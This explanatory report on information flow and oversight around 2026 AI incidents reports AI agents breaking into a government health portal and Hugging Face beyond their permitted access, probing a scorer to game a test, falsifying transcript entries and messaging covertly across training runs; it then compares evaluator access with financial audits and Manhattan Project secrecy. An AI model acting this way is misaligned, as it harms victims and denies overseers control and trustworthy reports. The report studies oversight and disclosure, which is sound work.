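The NSA signed both government statements, so their different wording does not show that some offices knew more than others. The two statements can also both be true. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a military secret that must stay safe for 20 years may be in danger now, even if nobody can read it yet, while a card payment made today is not.

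The joint statement was also narrower than it might have sounded. The three offices denied a threat that was both immediate and widespread, which left open an immediate threat to a few systems. They may not have meant to suggest one, but someone deciding whether to replace a hospital's software this month would want to know if it existed, and couldn't find out from the statement. As in Crawford and Sobel's theory of vague reports, the reader gets a range that covers quite different situations. The officials had a better excuse for being vague than the executive in that theory, since a more exact statement might have helped an attacker.

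*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, although they advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly anyway. Even so, Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply that week, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Anyone who knew of the warning in advance could therefore have profited from it.

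The administration and the two companies issued coordinated statements on 5 December to ease the fears. One US official said, "People don't need to hoard food. The world is not ending" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The White House also shared the companies' statement. Because the two sides had agreed on what to disclose, their statements do not independently confirm each other.

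Some companies knew more than the public. In a post on 2 December, Prince said that Cloudflare had been briefed and could not give all the details. But he advised organisations to assume that anything using either of two very common encryption methods could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The joint government statement had not specified which systems were affected. Prince's advice does not confirm which they were, but engineers could see from it where someone who had been briefed would look first.

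Early knowledge is valuable here mostly because upgrades are slow. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They could start as soon as they understood the weaknesses, while a bank that first heard of them on 2 December started later. Outsiders can't calculate how much later without the discovery dates.

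The case also tests the worry that the June export order might make Anthropic less open with the US government. In Adams and Ferreira's theory, an executive tells a board less when the board is likely to use the information to intervene, and the government had intervened against Anthropic in June. By its own account, the company still reported the weaknesses promptly. This is only weak evidence against the worry, because the weaknesses affected the company's own systems, and officials would probably have been furious to discover that it had hidden them. A finding that threatened only a product launch would be a better test.

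### Whether Congress and allied governments heard earlier

It is not publicly known whether Congress or any allied government learned of the cryptographic weaknesses before 2 December. In their statement, OpenAI and Anthropic mention telling only "the US government", and do not name an office or refer to Congress or other countries. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the three agencies said in their joint statement that they would keep working with Congress, industry and state and local governments, but this does not establish that any member of Congress had heard about these weaknesses.

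The lack of a public record is poor evidence that nobody told them, because such a briefing would probably have been secret. US law requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of their activities. The NSA may have briefed those committees, or it could have decided that learning of a flaw from a company that volunteered it did not count as an intelligence activity. Even if the committees knew, most members of Congress do not sit on them, and those who do could not have discussed a classified briefing with their colleagues.

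Allied governments may likewise have heard through secret channels. American and British codebreakers have worked closely together since the 1940s. If the NSA passed the finding to GCHQ, its British counterpart, Britain's AI testers at UK AISI may still not have known. Governments outside the Five Eyes would have been less likely to hear this way, though their banks and ministries rely on the same cryptography.

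If a foreign government did first learn of the problem on 2 December, it had no more warning than the public. The NSA guidance it received was written mainly for the most sensitive US networks and their contractors. In it, the NSA told operators to remove various unapproved encryption methods but did not mention that anyone had broken or weakened them, so a foreign official could not use the guidance to work out which method was the problem.

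### The US testing centre

A company's report to the US government may reach one office and not another. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued the December statement, but CAISSI (formerly CAISI) did not sign it. The centre may still have known, especially since its parent, NIST, writes the post-quantum standards that the agencies want everyone to adopt. But the officials who test frontier models are not necessarily the first to hear what those models have done.

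CAISI was in a weak position by then, as the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. At an assumed $300,000 a year per expert including overheads, which is modest for this field, the whole budget would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing power. A director appointed in April lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been doubling as acting director.

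The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre tests OpenAI's models, and the company may benefit from supporting it because the two already had an agreement and a favourable government test can reassure customers.

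When an office publishes only some of its results, readers can at least wonder about the missing ones. But if it stops publishing entirely, they can't tell whether a test of any given model went badly, went well, or never took place.

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had formally set up his Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI risks.

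Supporters of closer ties argue that the centre would gain prominence and perhaps money. They could add that a safety finding would pass through fewer people before reaching the president's staff, who can act on it. A small office inside the Commerce Department might otherwise struggle to get attention in an emergency.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, and that decisions about cybersecurity or biological weapons would become political. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could make policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objected to the secrecy. He thought the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that needed executive discretion, and that this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

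Both sides could be right, since the president's staff could learn more about frontier models while Congress and the public learn less. Publishing the findings, except for details that would help attackers, would better inform Congress and the public, and the findings could still go directly to the White House. The lack of written rules is harder to defend, because without them outsiders can't tell who may change a finding or whether anyone has.

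The new reporting line probably didn't cause the halt in publication. Congress was already asking about the halt in August, and in November the former officials described the request to report to the White House as recent. The loss of two directors, a shortage of staff or an earlier instruction could each explain the halt, but the Associated Press doesn't say which did.

The centre's tests may also miss problems. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, pointed out that older methods check only an agent's final result, such as whether it booked the right flight. It can do that and still make a serious mistake on the way. To notice such mistakes, testers have to read every step, which takes more time and money. If the centre can't afford this, no official will learn of them from its tests.

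Companies are setting up internal testing teams and hiring outside evaluators, as they promised in the White House accord, and some people question whether the government needs its own testers as well. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, said that the mission of government evaluators had become unclear. But companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. They can do the same to CAISI while its access is voluntary, although a company might be more reluctant to shut out a government that regulates its exports.

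### What the White House and Congress each know

In August, the month Congress began asking about the missing test reports, the White House was also working out a process with AI companies that could influence how they develop and use advanced models. Many of the details were confidential, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026).

Some details may deserve protection, because a description of which safeguards officials had asked for, and why, could reveal to an attacker which ones were weak. But Congress could receive such details in private, as it does for weapons programmes, and legislators need at least to know what companies have agreed to report and to whom. Otherwise they can't tell whether a company that has disclosed nothing has broken an agreement.

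Congressional committees can call officials and executives to testify, demand documents and refuse to fund an agency that will not answer. But like company directors, committee members first have to know what to ask about. In November 2026, a senator who had never heard of the cryptographic weaknesses could have demanded everything CAISSI knew about a named model, but would have had little reason to ask the NSA about those weaknesses.

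Members of the British Parliament are in a similar position, even though their country's institute is better funded. UK AISI reports to ministers, and a minister confirmed in April that the institute had tested Mythos and acted on the results. Other members could read the published assessment, but it left out anything the institute considered too sensitive to release.

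## How did news of the 2026 incidents spread, and who could check it?

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a non-public portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Officials can find out what a model can do by testing it, but they usually learn of an incident only when the developer or the victim notices it and tells them.

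### Dates and delays

The table lists incidents in which a developer's models did things they weren't permitted to do. A dash marks a missing date, and "by" marks the latest possible date for an event.

| Incident | Date | Developer knew | Affected party or government told | Public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models upload files to public websites without asking the user | October 2025 and January 2026 | By 16 September 2026 | — | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
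| Several developers: dozens of incidents | By May 2026 | — | — | May 2026 | METR |
| Anthropic: models enter three organisations' systems during tests | From April 2026 | By 30 July | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: agents in separate training runs exchange messages | From May 2026 | Late May | — | 5 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: agents enter the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 10 September | 10 September | — | OpenAI |
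| OpenAI: agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face found the attack itself, by 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI: agents use four accounts on other services in the same incident | July 2026 | By 28 July | OpenAI was notifying owners on 28 July | 28 July | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: agents take over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | 19 July 2026 | 19 July | OpenAI was the affected party | 5 August | OpenAI |
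| Meta: models hack real systems in pre-release tests | — | By 26 August 2026 | — | By 26 August | Meta |
| OpenAI: its latest model reaches the internet during training | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September | — | By 25 September | OpenAI |

The Medicare case comes from the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, which also mentions a leak of 53 ChatGPT users' images and a German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a covert message board. The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios reported Meta's admission. The Decoder wrote that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, which presumably include Google.

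Some of the delays had two parts, the time a developer took to detect an incident and the time it then took to tell anyone outside the company.

| Incident | Time to detect | Time to tell | Total | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day | 10 days | Nobody at OpenAI knew of the attack, though staff had seen earlier warnings |
| OpenAI's own systems | Less than a day | 17 days | 17 days | Staff knew, but the public did not |
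| Messages between training runs | Up to 26 days | About 70 days | Up to 96 days | A team knew, but the news did not travel far |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | 84 days, to the government | Nobody knew, or somebody knew and did not pass it on |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | Unclear | Unclear | 91 to 120 days | The same two possibilities |
| File uploads of October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | 320 to 350 days | The same two possibilities |
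| Internet access in September | At most 5 days | At most 5 days | At most 5 days | Staff knew and stopped the training run |

The date OpenAI discovered the Medicare portal break-in is missing, and it matters for judging how the company responded. If the date was 9 September, OpenAI needed better monitoring but told the government promptly, whereas if it was 19 June, OpenAI withheld the news for twelve weeks.

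### Learning from the victim

OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack partly from Hugging Face, which announced the attack on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI got in touch that day or the next, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity in its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face said it already had. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies that exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the suspicious activity and the attack were the same incident.

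In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity in OpenAI's own systems, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had also discovered the attack on Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, as Lawfare noted, so the authorities heard of it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

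Outsiders also seem to have revealed the wiki incident, since OpenAI confirmed it after a group of researchers had publicised it. Hugging Face would have made the attack public whatever OpenAI did, although OpenAI might have kept its own role quiet for longer. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the public knew of the hacking only because the companies chose to disclose it, which goes too far in this case but better describes Anthropic's three breaches.

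The table omits incidents that nobody has disclosed, so the true delays are probably longer than the listed ones. Recent incidents are also likely to look as if they were disclosed faster than old ones, because the slow disclosures haven't happened yet. If agents broke into another government portal on 20 September, the news would come out on 13 December after a delay of 84 days, or in August or September 2027 if it took as long as news of the October 2025 file uploads. The five-day disclosure in September therefore doesn't show that OpenAI now discloses incidents faster in general.

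### OpenAI's explanations

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that incidents had gone uncaught because OpenAI had lacked sufficient security controls and its models had improved faster than it expected. He said the company was disclosing incidents voluntarily because the industry had no common standard. Many security experts, however, said basic precautions would have prevented many of the incidents.

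OpenAI did act on one warning shortly before the Hugging Face attack. On 4 July, heavy traffic from its agents caused an outage in an internal system. The company opened a security investigation the next day, paused some evaluations, made repairs and approved a restart on 7 July. The attack began four days later. None of the three conditions fits this warning well, because the people who received it responded, but their response wasn't enough.

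OpenAI also revised its account as it learned more. On 21 July it described one of the two models involved as a "pre-release model". On 28 July it said this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that it had identified nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. The Medicare break-in, in which OpenAI's agents entered a government system, had happened 40 days earlier. OpenAI may not have known of it, or may have judged it less serious, but a reader of the statement would not have guessed that it had happened.

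OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. But Axios reported that an internal model from the same family gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, in a separate test.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent two days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI then invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data, bringing the total to six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding. A report based on only the first two days would have been considerably weaker.

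They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

OpenAI said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to a test. In their most important correction, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce acceptable answers. The agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had reached those answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check this and would have accepted the answers, so an executive who saw only the scores could have credited the model with skills it had not shown.

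The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The research prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the examples the investigators found were small experiments. A shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring, and it is more credible from Greenblatt than it would be from OpenAI.

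OpenAI set narrow limits on the work. The agreement covered seven questions, and almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer was largely yes. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, which gave agents assigned to those programs more reason to cheat.

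The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not say whether managers should have stopped them.

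The investigators could not question the research prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators wrote that, apart from removals marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked removal concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the prototype.

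The amount of material was as much of an obstacle for the investigators as the terms. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words). Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They also couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

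They could check some of what OpenAI gave them. They picked 100 messages at random and searched their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From the results, they estimated that the transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. This is good evidence that OpenAI had not withheld many participants' transcripts, at least among those that used the main message board.

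### Evidence that OpenAI did not control

Hugging Face published its own analysis on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini found it the more technical of the two, with evidence from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI contributed to the analysis but did not control what Hugging Face's records contained. An outsider checking a developer's account should therefore start with the victim, if there is one and it kept good logs.

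Other parts of OpenAI's account have no such check. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that its models can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure under the settings used for ChatGPT. The claim may be true, but the outside investigators' agreement did not cover safeguards. The report also omits staff's instructions to the agents, according to Forlini. Wijk and colleagues describe those instructions in general terms and say that staff told the agents to use only the intended method.

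State officials can demand some of the missing evidence. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others asked it to preserve documents. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a permanent federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams. METR has proposed a more modest system in which developers would log every incident and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the developer's own investigation. This system could start sooner, but a developer could still decide which incidents counted as the worst.

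### The promise of embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could see warnings before an attack, whereas the August investigators arrived afterward. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depended on the company's monitoring and its response to alerts, neither of which an evaluator can observe with only a copy of the model.

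On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month, both companies also promised outside assessments in the White House accord, which set a looser standard.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that requirement if the joint group counts as significant business.

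METR is a more independent evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Its criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company being evaluated. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six METR staff received company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

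METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can have material removed only in certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture. METR may describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. This is a large improvement on the terms METR accepted before. METR had to get OpenAI's approval to publish a review of its tests on an open-weight model (METR, 2025). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies involved approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

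Even narrow categories can cover the best evidence. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment, but this is an imperfect test of the new terms because METR had started that work before Anthropic announced them.

Anthropic has also created two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information than METR but may publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. If an evaluator publishes nothing, readers therefore need to know its level of access before drawing conclusions.

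### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

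On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work against their developers without detection | Six people for four months; it can use what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
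| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

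The assessors have no access to Slack and are limited in whom they can talk to. None is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could study a model's transcripts for months without learning that an employee had already warned an executive about them.

OpenAI says the assessors will get some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. It calls these the first assessments and plans a broader one with Transluce in early 2027. The former employees saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise. That is a fair criticism of the first phase, but later phases could still fulfil the promise if OpenAI widens access.

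Apollo's terms do give it some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

### How an embedded evaluator differs from a hired auditor

The financial auditor of a listed American company offers a useful comparison, because its client also pays for the work and holds the evidence:

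| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Financial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of internal risk staff | Selected models, records and staff, for agreed questions | Whatever records it needs for its opinion |
| Independence | No equity in the company; access depends on Anthropic's consent | Access depends on OpenAI's consent | The client pays, but law bars financial stakes and most business ties, and a regulator inspects the auditor |
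| Publication | Its own reports, with limited redactions | Two reports, with redactions for confidentiality | A short opinion in a standard form; most details stay confidential |

METR can tell the public much more than a financial auditor can, because it can publish a surprising finding in its own words, while an auditor mostly states whether the accounts meet a standard. But the auditor has legal protection that METR lacks, since a listed company must be audited and must announce a change of auditor. Anthropic promised METR access voluntarily, so METR has some reason to avoid offending it.

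Accenture's position is weaker than either. American rules on auditors would probably disqualify a firm that ran a joint business with its client. An evaluator that takes no fee avoids part of this problem, but someone else has to pay its staff, and very few funders can afford large teams at several developers.

Access is also of little use without skill. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Financial auditors can compare a company's books with thousands of pages of accounting rules, but AI evaluators have no agreed rule for how many sandbox escapes are too many or how quickly a developer should tell a victim.

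### A standards body run by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, apparently under the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI had said in September that it wanted to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, researchers, regulators and standards bodies.

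Common disclosure rules would make the companies' reports easier to compare. If every developer had to publish when an incident began, when staff first saw it and when the company told the victim, outsiders could tell whether the developer in the Medicare case was slow to detect the incident or slow to disclose it. Developers know which of these dates they can get from their logs, so they should help write the rules.

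They also have an interest in rules they can easily meet. Three companies could agree to define an incident so narrowly that the wiki case wouldn't count, or to count time only from when senior managers hear of a problem. OpenAI knew about the messages between training runs for 70 days, but under the second rule very few of those days might have counted.

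## What happened when earlier decision-makers knew unequal amounts?

Investigators of the 2026 AI incidents have mostly had to rely on what developers gave them. Historians of older technologies have more evidence, because courts, archives and official inquiries have made many memos, minutes and diaries public. These historians can often establish who received a warning, though they still argue about what that person understood.

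### The atomic bomb

In a March 1942 note, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the project to build an atomic bomb and demanded "absolute secrecy". The note is included in *Documents from Restricted Data*, a collection by the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, enforced this secrecy by compartmentalising the work, and many workers did not know they were helping to make a bomb. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, Groves banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from other sites, although the designers needed both.

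Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wanted its scientists to talk freely to each other and started a regular meeting on technical questions. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, complained that the meeting covered too much of the project, and the two men agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. The project's security precautions did not stop two of the laboratory's scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, from passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

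| Person or group | What they knew about the project | When |
|---|---|---|
| Seven leaders in Congress | Its purpose and cost | During the war, from official briefings |
| House subcommittee on military spending | That some large budget requests were for a secret project | During the war, in closed sessions |
| Most other members of Congress | Rumours from constituents | During the war |
| Senator Harry Truman | That the army was acquiring land in Washington state for a secret purpose | June 1943 |
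| President Truman | The project's history, plans and timetable | 25 April 1945 |
| Joseph Stalin | That the Americans were building a bomb | From spies, before Truman hinted at it on 24 July 1945 |

Most of Congress funded the atomic bomb without knowing what the money was for. The project had spent about $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. Officials hid the requests in the army's budget, and the few leaders who knew told colleagues on the spending committees not to question certain items. One senator recalled that General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, asked for a billion dollars and for no questions about its purpose. The senator said the committee asked only whether a billion would be enough.

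Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, disputes the common claim that Congress was not informed, noting that the Manhattan Project depended on help from congressional leaders. He is right about those leaders, but they were 7 of 531 members. Patterson (1945), a senior War Department official, wrote in a memo that he and Marshall had also mentioned the project to the subcommittee's members "in a general way". Congress kept formal authority over the money, but most members exercised it by trusting a colleague who trusted the secretary of war, Henry Stimson.

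Truman nearly found out about the project in 1943, when a Senate inquiry he led into waste in defence contracts began asking about the land in Washington state. Stimson asked him to drop the subject, and he agreed on the understanding that Stimson took full responsibility. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, he did not know the project existed until Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945 and he became president.

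Thirteen days later, Stimson and Groves gave Truman his first full briefing. Groves brought a 23-page report and Stimson a three-page memo on the bomb's consequences for civilisation. The meeting lasted at most 45 minutes. Groves recalled years later that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material in that time.

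Truman may therefore have misunderstood what he was allowing. Stimson persuaded him to take Kyoto, a historic capital, off the list of targets. On 25 July, Truman wrote in his journal that "military objectives and soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". Most scholars have not taken this as his sincere belief. Wellerstein does, and argues that Truman learned that Hiroshima was a city only after the bombing. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein argues that Stimson had exaggerated the contrast between the two places to save Kyoto.

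Truman may not have expected a second bomb so soon either. On 24 July, Stimson showed him a telegram that gave dates of about 6 August and about 24 August for two bombs of the "tested type", which used plutonium. The telegram did not mention the army's untested uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time as the first of these. A reader who missed the significance of "tested" would have expected only one bomb in early August. The army dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

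On 10 August, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready within about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Truman told his cabinet that day that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. He had had the power to stop it since April, but he seems to have used it only after he learned what the bombs did.

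Historians disagree about how much Truman decided. The Department of Energy's historians say he approved the order to attack. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had found no evidence from the time that Truman saw it. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, sets out the older positions. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that Truman made a real choice between forms of diplomacy and warfare, while Robert Norris says Truman made "a decision not to override previous plans to use the bomb".

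Wellerstein's explanation, which he calls an interpretation, fits the journal well. But it relies partly on the lack of records of other conversations, and Truman may have learned things that nobody wrote down.

### The scientists' warnings

Some of the project's scientists in Chicago wanted to influence that decision. On 11 June 1945, a group led by James Franck finished a report arguing against an unannounced attack on Japan and proposing first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Franck took it to Washington the next day. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town, so Franck left the report with an assistant. Project authorities later inked out some sentences in every copy, according to a note published with *The Franck Report* (1945).

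The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says it is uncertain whether Stimson saw the report. If he did, he also saw a cover note by the physicist Arthur Compton, who complained that the group had ignored the lives the bomb might save. Eugene Rabinowitch, the report's main writer, later said the scientists had felt "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

Leo Szilard, another Chicago physicist, then organised a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. The museum counts 69 signatures at Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where military authorities stopped people circulating the petition. They said it was a security risk because it implied that a usable bomb existed. Compartmentalisation had already limited the number of signatures, since people who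 did not know they were making a bomb could not object to its use.

Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who gave it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who gave it to Groves. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August. Stimson's assistant marked it secret and filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the attack on Hiroshima.

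This case belongs under "someone knew and did not pass it on", and unlike many such cases it involved a lie and a deliberate delay. It is less clear that delivering the Franck report would have changed anything. Four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, had considered a demonstration and told Stimson's committee that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", so Stimson had access to the opposite advice from people he trusted more. The report might have mattered more to Truman, because it described bombs that could destroy ten square miles of a city, which Truman needed to hear if Wellerstein is right.

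### Nuclear war plans around 1960

By 1960 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and a new plan for using them, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, studied nuclear command at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. In his 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he wrote that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, had hidden their overall war plan from civilian leaders, including the secretary of defense. He said they had told their staff not to mention even its title to civilians.

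Ellsberg learned of the plan from officers who thought the arrangement was wrong. He wrote a list of detailed questions about it, which survives in his papers as *Questions on the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP), 1960*. Until then, a secretary of defense could not have asked for the plan because he had never heard its name. Civilian officials who asked such questions would show the chiefs that they now knew the plan existed, and the chiefs would find it hard to answer with generalities.

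Ellsberg says that in 1961 he drafted a question for the White House to send the chiefs, asking how many people would die if they carried out their plans. He half expected them to admit that they had never worked it out, but they had, and they replied quickly. He describes their answer as "600 million dead" in an interview with Hertsgaard, in *The Secret Daniel Ellsberg Really Worries About*.

Researchers can compare several parts of his account with records that the government has since declassified:

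| What Ellsberg wrote | What other records add |
|---|---|
| The chiefs hid their overall plan from civilian leaders | Senior civilians did get briefings on the SIOP, including Defense Secretary Thomas Gates in December 1960, his successor Robert McNamara in February 1961 and President Kennedy that September |
| President Eisenhower had let some commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency without asking him | Declassified orders confirm it |
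| The chiefs expected about 600 million deaths | Another 1961 estimate by their staff gave about 212 million in the Soviet Union and China; his figure also included Europe and neutral countries |
| He drafted new guidance for war planning in 1961 | The chiefs released a redacted copy of his draft in 1983 |

Copies of the draft are on Ellsberg's website, under *Basic National Security Policy (BNSP)*. His claim about Eisenhower's orders is the most impressive, because officials had long treated the president's sole control as a fact and the documents came out decades later. The 600 million figure is harder to check. Ellsberg lost many of his nuclear papers when a storm destroyed their hiding place, and his figure for the Soviet Union and China alone was well above the other estimate. The two estimates may cover deaths over different periods.

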